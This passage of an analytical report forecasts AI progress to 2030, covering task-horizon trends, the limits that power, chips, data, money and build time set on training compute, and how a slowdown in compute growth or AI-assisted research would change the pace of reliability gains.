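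The case for error recovery is weaker. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes can finish long tasks even if its error rate per step hardly changes. Ord concluded from the 2025 data that agents were not good at this, since a constant failure rate leaves no room for recovery. People seemed better at it. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% at 12 hours with a constant failure rate, but their actual rate at 12 hours was more than 20%. The ratios between 50% and 80% horizons have been higher since then, as one would expect if agents had learned to recover, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks has the same effect.

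AI itself may account for some of the recent speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year and its orders of magnitude now accumulate twice as fast, the formula gives 0.36 nines a year at α = 0.154, half the 0.72 implied by METR's typical slope and recent doubling time. AI's help can't explain the earlier part of the gap, because horizons were already doubling much faster than every 20 months before AI did a significant share of the research.

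## Power, chips, money and build time as limits around 2030

Every projection so far assumes that developers can keep multiplying training compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), the main study of whether they can, estimated the largest training run that each of several limits would allow by 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible.

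| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power, several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Text, images and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Delays inside and between chips |

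The study projected that power would be the first limit and chips the second. It did not settle whether anyone would pay for such a training run, which would need hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware.

Training compute has since moved ahead of the study's baseline. At fourfold growth a year, the largest run would have gone from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 to 2 × 10^26 a year later, but training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in July 2025. If compute grows fivefold a year from there, the largest run will reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in spring 2029 and 3 × 10^30 at the end of 2030, and the 2030 figure is above the top of the study's range for power.

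### Power

The study's power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP uses 5,000 times as much compute. But the study projected that each watt of capacity would deliver 24 times as much compute per run by 2030: 4 times from more efficient chips, 2 times from 8-bit arithmetic and 3 times from longer runs. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

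Newer data could lower or raise this estimate. The study assumed that chips do 28% more work per watt each year. In a later paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI found a gain of 40% a year for leading AI chips, which would cut the requirement to about 3 GW. But the estimate also assumes a training run three times as long as Llama's, or 216 days. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, cites recent reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. If runs stay at Llama's 72 days, the requirement triples, to 9 GW with the faster efficiency gains and 17 GW with the slower ones.

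The joint paper forecasts that the largest run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. Its method is to divide growth in compute by the growth in efficiency and in run length:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

With middle values of 4.5, 1.33 and 1.15, forecast power demand grows 2.9-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold in the past. The paper did not model in detail whether suppliers could meet this demand, and called the upper end of the forecast especially uncertain.

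Fivefold growth would need far more. A run of 3 × 10^30 operations, completed in just under nine months at 30% of peak 8-bit speed, would take about 220 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's fleet had roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. If that ratio improves 40% a year, the run would draw about 45 GW at the end of 2030, nearly four times OpenAI's total expected capacity in 2027.

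Forecasts of supply differ widely. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, projects that electricity use by data centres of all kinds will grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or 14% a year. The 2024 study assumed almost the same rate, 15%, for US data centre capacity. But its central case has US capacity for AI growing 47% a year to 30 GW, while the IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres worldwide to triple in five years, or 25% a year.

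If electricity use grew 25% a year and chips did 40% more work per watt each year, the world's computing power would grow only about 1.75-fold a year, which is probably too low. In 2025 electricity use at these sites rose 50% while the compute stock roughly tripled, a larger gap than chip efficiency can explain. The IEA's satellite tracking also found that the capacity of "AI factories", its term for data centres designed for AI, more than tripled in 18 months. The joint paper describes more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2030 as plausible. At 60% average utilisation, 100 GW would use about 525 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of the IEA's total for all data centres.

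The IEA's November 2026 outlook again projects that data center power demand will double by 2030. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the outlook involves $4 trillion of spending and 93 large AI factories with a combined projected capacity of around 50 GW. The average site would have just over half a gigawatt, so a 4 GW run would need eight sites and a 16 GW run about thirty. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* adds that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than their grids can now supply.

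Developers can afford the power. The 2024 study estimated that paying for new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, rising to 40% by 2030. The difficulty is the wait for equipment and grid connections. In the US, transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete, new power plants recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of projects in connection queues worldwide, including renewables, storage and data centres. It estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect in the near term.

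Some developers are building their own gas plants instead. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the US. These projects also face delays. Orders for gas turbines jumped 70% in 2025, and only about a fifth of the US projects have begun clearing land or building. To supply a data centre reliably without the grid, a developer must also install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site demands. A 5 GW campus would need 6.5 to 8.5 GW of turbines.

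### Training across several sites

A company can also get around a local shortage by spreading one training run over several data centres. Each site processes part of a batch of data, and the sites then exchange their updates to the model. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way.

The 2024 study estimated how large a training run could be if an 11,000 km fibre loop linked the major US data centres. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per update, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

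Bandwidth is a tighter limit. Exchanging one update for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about 5 seconds through a single network switch available in 2024, which caps the run at 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Using many switches in parallel, and better ones by 2030, raises the cap to between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31. Laying more fibre costs little compared with the chips, so distance probably won't stop developers.

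The total power one company controls matters more. The study's figure of 8 GW is based on a guess that the largest company would have a third of US capacity for AI, or 10 GW, and devote 80% of it to one run. Company plans now exceed that 10 GW. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. But 80% for one run looks too high, because AI companies split their power roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. If OpenAI had 12 GW and used a third of it for one training run, that run would get 4 GW. OpenAI could therefore reach the bottom of the 4 to 16 GW range about three years early, if its sites open on time.

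### Chips

An AI chip combines processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which quickly feed data to the processors. Joining the two requires advanced packaging. In 2024, shortages of packaging and memory limited chip output more than the supply of processors did. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026.

The 2024 study projected that the number of AI chips made would grow 30% to 100% a year and that chip speed would grow 44% a year. Together, these rates give 1.9- to 2.9-fold annual growth in the computing power produced. The computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is within that range.

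The study's median case also looks achievable. It assumes that one run can use 100 million H100-equivalents, or about 26% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 385 million. The world had about 16 million in use at the end of 2025, so the stock would need to grow 1.9-fold a year to reach that total by the end of 2030, which is slower than in 2025, when it tripled.

Memory is the current obstacle. In April 2026, the IEA reported that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory had developed over the previous six months, and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory, advanced packaging, turbines, transformers and grid connections on a timeline of bottlenecks that extends to six years.

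The next obstacle is likely to be the capacity of the fabrication plants, or fabs, that make the processors. AI companies have expanded quickly because they started with a small share of the most advanced production lines and could outbid makers of phones and other devices. The study estimated that the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would take only about 5% of one group of TSMC's advanced lines. A reader commenting on Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) put the share at 5% to 10% and estimated that AI chip production was growing 65% a year. At that rate, if the share was 10% in 2025 and total capacity grows 10% a year, AI chips would take half of the capacity by 2029. The reader expects production growth to fall to about 30% a year once the spare capacity is gone. Another reader expects fab capacity to become a problem around 2028.

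Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimate that upgrading a chip fab takes about two years and building a leading-edge one from scratch takes four to five. Chipmakers therefore have to decide on most of the new fabs for 2030 by about the end of 2026.

### Data and latency

Training data are the least certain limit. The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, 30 times the largest known training sets of the time. Because developers should enlarge the model in proportion to the data, 30 times more text supports 900 times more compute, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Training compute growing fivefold a year would pass that level in late 2028.

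Nesov expects text to run out sooner, because the mixture-of-experts models that many developers now prefer need several times more text for the parameters they use on each token. By his estimate, a highly sparse model trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times. He cites research that found little harm from about five repetitions and diminishing benefits up to about 15.

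Images, video and synthetic data could fill the gap. The study estimated that visual data might allow runs ten times larger than text alone. Synthetic data could go further in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but generating it might take as much compute as the training itself, which would halve the training developers get from each unit of compute.

Latency becomes a problem only at the end of the decade. A model processes each batch of data layer by layer, and chips need a few millionths of a second to exchange results at every step. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so at some size a run can't finish within nine months, no matter how many chips it uses. The study put that size at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. Fivefold growth would reach the lower figure at the end of 2030.

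### Money

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mainly data centres, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that total capital spending on AI would approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion, or almost 1% of world output. Capital spending already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits.

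Forecasters expect growth to continue, but at a slower pace. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* reports that Bank of America expects data centre spending to grow 45% a year, from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion by 2028. The IEA notes that companies can no longer fund the build-out from their own balance sheets, which makes it sensitive to interest rates and investors' mood.

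Revenue has so far supported the optimists. The 2024 study suggested that investors would take it as evidence for further scaling if a new generation of models earned over $20 billion in its first year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. Quarterly growth had dropped from about 144% to 47%, but 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7-fold growth a year.

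The companies have also made commitments that depend on this growth continuing. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. According to Fortune, Anthropic's future spending commitments total about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

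### How long the leaders can outgrow the industry

In May 2026 Epoch AI worked out how long the leading developers could keep increasing their share of the world's compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of it and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

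After that, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. Epoch AI currently estimates that performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so to keep quadrupling compute annually, the industry would have to increase its spending 2.7-fold a year (4 / 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

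The timing depends on small differences in growth. If the leaders quadruple their compute each year while the world total grows 2.5-fold, in line with recent chip sales, their share goes from 20% to 80% in three years instead of five. If they only triple it, this takes more than seven years. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If performance per dollar also rises 1.49-fold a year, their compute is growing about 6-fold and 4.5-fold, faster than in any of these cases. Such growth and demand for chips from other developers would each bring the limit forward.

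Progress in compute would continue after the limit is reached. Chips would keep improving, and a company could still enlarge its biggest training run by taking capacity from experiments or users.

### The useful length of a run

A very long training run can become outdated before it finishes, because someone who starts later can use better chips and better methods. Epoch AI calculated the point at which extending a run stops paying off, assuming that methods improve 3-fold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold. Together they improve 4.05-fold. A run that must end on a given date and lasts d years then has

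effective compute proportional to d × 4.05^(−d)

The first factor rises with the length of the run, and the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier, with older technology. The product is highest at d = 1/ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach the optimal length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

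Developers may stop training well before the optimum of 8.6 months, because the last months add little effective compute. A 4.3-month run has 82% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run, and a two-month run has half. Releasing a model months earlier could easily be worth that loss. Faster progress in methods also shortens the optimum, to only 4.6 months at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year.

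Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster. They could do that by speeding up construction or using more sites, but they would then reach the limits on power and chips sooner.

### Build time

Edelman and Ho argue that compute growth will slow even if companies have the money, because each larger project takes longer to complete. They call the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model its lead time.

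| What the company must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

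From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises about 10,000-fold and lead time rises by four to five years, or roughly a year per tenfold increase in investment. Investors are unlikely to commit a thousand times more money at once when returns are uncertain. Edelman and Ho expect them to raise spending perhaps tenfold at a time and wait for the results of each step. Longer steps would therefore slow the whole expansion.

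They illustrate this with OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With growing lead times, they put the date at about 2035. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, so a single delay of one year per tenfold increase would move the date only to about 2032. The other three years of delay come from lead times accumulating over successive steps.

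Edelman and Ho are more confident that growth will slow than they are about how much. They allow that lead times might rise by only 4 months per tenfold increase instead of 8, although their headline figure is about a year. Investors may also not need to wait for deployment if benchmarks become good enough to predict returns. Some projects go much faster than the table suggests, and xAI's Colossus took only 122 days. The argument applies to a company's whole compute stock, so Edelman and Ho thought training runs could continue to grow fivefold a year for another one or two years by taking a larger share of it.

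Events since then have moved faster than their model predicted. OpenAI's planned threefold increase in compute spending for 2026 is well above 2.2-fold. They expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Epoch AI also finds that gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, at the low end of the range in the table. No company has yet reached the scale at which it would need new fabs of its own, where the delays are longest.

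### Forecasts of continued growth and of a slowdown

*AI in 2030* predicts that training compute will keep growing 4- to 5-fold a year until 2030, when the largest models will use around 10^29 FLOP. It finds no insurmountable technical obstacle and treats investment as the main uncertainty. According to the paper, companies have already committed to enough hardware to sustain the trend until 2028. After that, AI revenue would have to keep growing about threefold a year to justify the expense.

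At the report's growth rates, frontier training runs would have little room to keep growing by the end of the decade. The report puts growth in the world's installed computing capacity at 2.3-fold a year and estimates that a frontier run used about 2.5% of that capacity while it was operating. If runs grow fourfold a year without getting longer, that share rises to about 40% in five years. At fivefold growth, it exceeds 100%. Longer runs would need a smaller share, but according to the report, runs are unlikely to get much longer.

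Nesov predicts a sharp slowdown in compute growth between 2027 and 2029. He compares the hardware behind three generations of models: about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022, 100,000 H100s in 2024 and 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Computing power rose about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year, while the cost of a training system rose 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he rules out unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, compute can increase only as chips get cheaper, by about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

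Spending has grown since he wrote, so his figure for 2028 now seems less extreme. A $140 billion system would take about 7% of the data centre spending that Bank of America forecasts for that year, though the $770 billion system would still take more than a third.

| Forecast | Growth in compute | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| *AI in 2030* | 4- to 5-fold a year for training runs until 2030 | Investment continues, supported by threefold yearly growth in AI revenue |
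| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading developers slow to the industry's pace within a few years | They use up the room to gain share, and AI doesn't transform the economy |
| Edelman and Ho | Company compute slows soon, training runs one or two years later | Investors wait for returns, and bigger projects take longer |
| Nesov | 3.55-fold a year, then 1.4-fold from 2027–2029 | Funding stops growing without a transformative commercial success |

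In both the most optimistic and the most pessimistic forecasts in the table, growth continues until about 2028 and then depends on revenue, but the forecasts differ on how much AI will earn by then. Neither forecaster had seen the 2026 revenue figures. Those figures favour the view of demand in *AI in 2030*, but shortages of memory and grid connections favour the view that growth will slow.

### Three compute paths

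The forecasts suggest three cases for the growth factor. In the table, the largest run uses 5 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, as the fivefold trend implies. The paths follow that trend until the end of 2028 and then separate. The spending column applies once developers can no longer gain share or lengthen their runs, and it assumes that performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49-fold a year.

| Path | Compute growth a year | Spending growth needed a year | Time for compute to grow tenfold | Largest run at the end of 2030 |
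|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 5-fold | 3.4-fold | 1.4 years | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Runs grow with chip sales | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.5 years | 8 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Spending goes flat | 1.5-fold | None | 5.7 years | 3 × 10^29 FLOP |

Fivefold growth to the end of 2030 is the least likely path. It would need about 45 GW for a single run and come close to the latency limit. Developers could sustain it for a year or two by shifting more of their chips into training. After that, spending would have to more than triple every year.

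The middle path continues the current trend, in which large cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending about 70% a year. At current gains in performance per dollar, that produces 2.5-fold growth in computing power a year. This path also becomes expensive, because spending that starts at $1 trillion in 2026 and grows at this rate reaches about $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of today's world output. If spending grew 45% a year instead, as Bank of America forecasts, computing power would grow 2.2-fold a year.

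On the third path, growth in the world's compute stock would slow gradually, because a constant budget still buys many chips compared with those already in place. If the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, 60 of every 100 units are less than a year old. With flat spending and chips that improve 1.49-fold a year, companies would add 89 units in the next year, then 133, then 198. If no chips wear out, the stock would grow 1.9-fold, 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold in those years, and annual growth would later approach 1.5-fold. Growth in the largest training runs could slow sooner if companies cut training budgets to serve more users.

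The long-run rate on this path depends on how fast chips improve. It would be 1.35-fold a year if performance per dollar returned to its earlier trend. If fab production keeps rising 30% a year and hardware improves 20% a year, the rate would be 1.56-fold. Weaker demand could also lower chipmakers' margins, which Nesov estimates make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Eliminating them would be a one-time gain, letting the same budget buy up to about two and a half times as much compute.

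## What happens to the pace when compute growth slows

Suppose that after 2028 the largest training runs grow 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, or only 1.5-fold because spending on compute stops rising. The formula uses the logarithm of the growth factor. With 2.5-fold growth, the share of the old compute-driven pace that remains is

log10 2.5 / log10 5 = 0.398 / 0.699 = 57%

and with 1.5-fold growth it is

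log10 1.5 / log10 5 = 0.176 / 0.699 = 25%

At α = 0.154, compute alone would then add a nine every 16 or 37 years instead of every 9.3. The percentages are the same for any α, because α multiplies both the old pace and the new one. A forecaster can therefore work out what share of the pace a slowdown would remove without knowing whether a nine takes 4 years or 29.

Each halving of the growth factor reduces the pace by the same amount, 0.046 nines a year at α = 0.154. A drop from 2.5-fold to 1.25-fold growth would therefore reduce the pace as much as a drop from 5-fold to 2.5-fold, and would leave only 14% of the original pace.

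On both paths compute still multiplies by a fixed factor every year, but growth could be slower than that. If chip factories raise their output by a fixed amount each year, and chip designers raise the speed of each chip by a fixed amount too, the world's compute stock grows roughly as the cube of the time since the build-out began. When compute grows as the power k of that time, going from year t0 to year t adds

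nines gained = α × k × log10(t / t0)

Each additional nine then multiplies the elapsed time by 10^(1/(αk)), which is about 146 for k = 3 and α = 0.154. Ten years into such a build-out, halving the error rate would take another 35 years, and halving it again would take about 156 more. Because the interval between nines would keep growing, a figure for nines per year would mean little.

### Whether methods slow too

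In the central projection, methods improve threefold a year and account for about 40% of the total pace. If they keep improving at that rate regardless of compute growth, the total falls to 74% of the projected pace when compute grows 2.5-fold a year and to 56% when it grows 1.5-fold. If progress in methods depends entirely on compute and slows in the same proportion, the total falls to 57% and 25%, respectively.

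The table shows how many tasks in every 10,000 a system would fail seven years after compute growth slows, if it failed 100 at the time of the slowdown. The tasks stay the same, and α is 0.154.

| Compute growth a year | Efficiency gain from methods a year | Share of the old pace | Years per nine | Failures per 10,000 after seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 100% | 5.5 | 5 |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold (independent of compute) | 74% | 7.4 | 11 |
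| 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold (dependent on compute) | 57% | 9.7 | 19 |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold (independent of compute) | 56% | 9.9 | 20 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold (dependent on compute) | 25% | 21.9 | 48 |

The third and fourth rows are nearly the same, so whether methods depend on compute affects the pace about as much as whether compute grows 2.5-fold or 1.5-fold.

Progress in methods probably depends partly on compute, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Some methods also help only at large scale. In the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.28. That advantage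 rises 1.57-fold a year when compute grows fivefold a year, but only 1.12-fold when compute grows 1.5-fold, even if researchers work just as hard.

Past growth can't show how strongly progress in methods depends on compute, because staff and chips increased together. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and the chip supply grew about 3.3-fold, while methods improved about threefold. Either more people or more chips could explain the steady progress in methods.

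### A model in which task length follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what happens if experiments are the only thing that limits progress in methods. Their model has two equations. In the first, a model's time horizon depends only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C:

horizon = F(A × C)

The second describes how quickly A improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

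E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much faster methods improve when researchers run more experiments, and b sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists have long used equations of this form to describe how research effort produces new ideas.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to A^(−b) × E^λ. For that rate to stay constant, the growth of E must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so

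growth rate of A = (λ/b) × growth rate of E

The growth rates here are logarithmic. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and the horizon follows:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth rate of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. In terms of the growth factors above, a horizon that doubles every 7 months would double every 12 months if compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold, and every 28 months if it fell to 1.5-fold.

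If compute growth slowed, the pace of progress would fall gradually over several years, as researchers worked through ideas from earlier experiments run while compute was growing faster. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at present growth rates, progress in methods adjusts to a change in compute with a half-life of months. The speed of adjustment is proportional to the growth rate, so at a quarter of today's growth the adjustment would take about four times as long.

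### How well the evidence supports the model

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant. If it is, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with the same slope in every model family. They compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share methods and differ mainly in training compute. They measured Llama's horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

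One shared slope fitted the 30 data points well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It explained 91% of the variation left after each model family and benchmark was given its own starting level (an R² of 0.906). The points flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, far more than is efficient for the smallest, so some models used their compute less efficiently than others. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the R² to 0.949, but a curve that flattens fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972.

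This supports the first equation but doesn't test the second, because comparing models that share the same methods can't show whether better methods need more experiments. The paper's evidence that they do is that OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew in parallel from 2018 to 2025, but anything else that grew exponentially over those years, such as staff numbers, would fit as well.

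An appendix adds human researchers to the second equation. It uses an earlier estimate that labour accounts for about two thirds of research effort at OpenAI, and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff has grown much more slowly than compute, and it would disappear if a company that bought fewer chips also hired fewer people.

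### A forecast based on OpenAI's plans

Whitfill and colleagues modeled a realistic slowdown using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the pace projected for 2029 to 2030. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

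In this forecast, AI systems first complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% success, in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach 80% success on those tasks seven years later than the old trend suggests, and 50% success on one-week tasks two years later. With the flattening curve, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, the delay for one-week tasks grows to seven years.

Higher reliability suffers a longer delay because the system has further to go when the slowdown begins. Everything it gains before then arrives on time. After that, each nine takes extra years, so

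delay = nines still to gain × increase in years per nine

If a system has 99% success when the slowdown starts, the delays are as follows, in years.

| Target | Nines to gain | 2.5-fold, methods independent | 2.5-fold, methods dependent | 1.5-fold, methods independent | 1.5-fold, methods dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 16 |
| 99.99% | 2 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 33 |
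| 99.999% | 3 | 5.7 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 49 |

These delays, unlike the percentages, do depend on α. Doubling α would halve every one of them.

The same rule works for task length, with doublings in place of nines, and it shows how severe a slowdown the forecast assumes. In 2025 a leading model's 50% horizon was typically four to five times its 80% horizon, or a little over two doublings longer. Those doublings account for the three extra years of delay at 80%, so each takes about 1.4 years longer than before, which raises the doubling time from seven months to about two years. Horizons and compute had both been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the slower doubling time corresponds to compute growth of roughly 1.4-fold a year. The forecast is therefore close to the case in which spending stops growing.

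### What later spending plans change

OpenAI now plans to triple its compute spending in 2026. In this model, a milestone arrives when research compute reaches a certain level, so extra compute before a slowdown makes every later milestone arrive sooner. Having twice as much compute when the slowdown starts brings those milestones forward by two years if compute then grows only 1.4-fold a year, or by nine months if it grows 2.5-fold.

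The growth rate after 2028 matters more. Bank of America forecasts that data centre spending will rise 45% a year until 2028. If spending kept rising at that rate afterwards, compute would grow 2.2-fold a year and, by the same rough arithmetic, horizons would double every 10 or 11 months. The delay for one-month tasks would shrink from seven years to about a year and a half at 80% success, and from four years to less than a year at 50%.

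The newer plans weaken the forecast, mainly because they make flat spending in 2029 look less likely than it did when the paper came out. But they are little help in predicting what investors will pay for in the 2030s, when most of the delay builds up.

### The speed-up that compute did not cause

The strongest evidence against proportionality is that horizons began doubling about every four months after 2024, although training compute did not accelerate to match. Epoch AI found strong signs of a speed-up in three of the four capability measures it examined. Overall, two straight lines fit the measures best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models start with a one-time jump and then improve two to three times as fast.

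The effect of slower compute growth depends on why progress sped up. If reasoning models get more from each increase in effective compute, γ has risen. Progress is then faster at any rate of compute growth, but the horizon's growth rate would still fall to 57% of its current value with 2.5-fold compute growth and to 25% with 1.5-fold. If the additional progress is unrelated to compute, only the earlier, compute-driven part of the growth rate would slow. The total would then fall to 75% of its current value with 2.5-fold compute growth and to 57% with 1.5-fold.

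A less favourable possibility is that developers were using up limited room to expand reinforcement learning faster than total compute. Once that room is gone, progress would slow even without a hardware slowdown, but models would keep their lead over the earlier trend. METR's uncertain 17-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was nearly two doublings above a seven-month trend from GPT-5. If horizons doubled every two years, two doublings would take about four years.

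### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes the case in which AI takes over research and progress is no longer limited by chips. This exclusion was easier to accept in 2025. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that Anthropic's researchers believed Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times, which he estimated would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute.

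By autumn the effect was larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. The finding is based on the company's version of a general capability index. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on it, and have gained about 29 a year since October 2025, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

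The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must largely take its judgement on trust. A single year of data is not enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger.

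In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from the doubling how much help researchers must be getting. Methods are only one source of progress, so they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Better methods depend on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she estimates a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to around 10. Staff at Anthropic informally report about 12.

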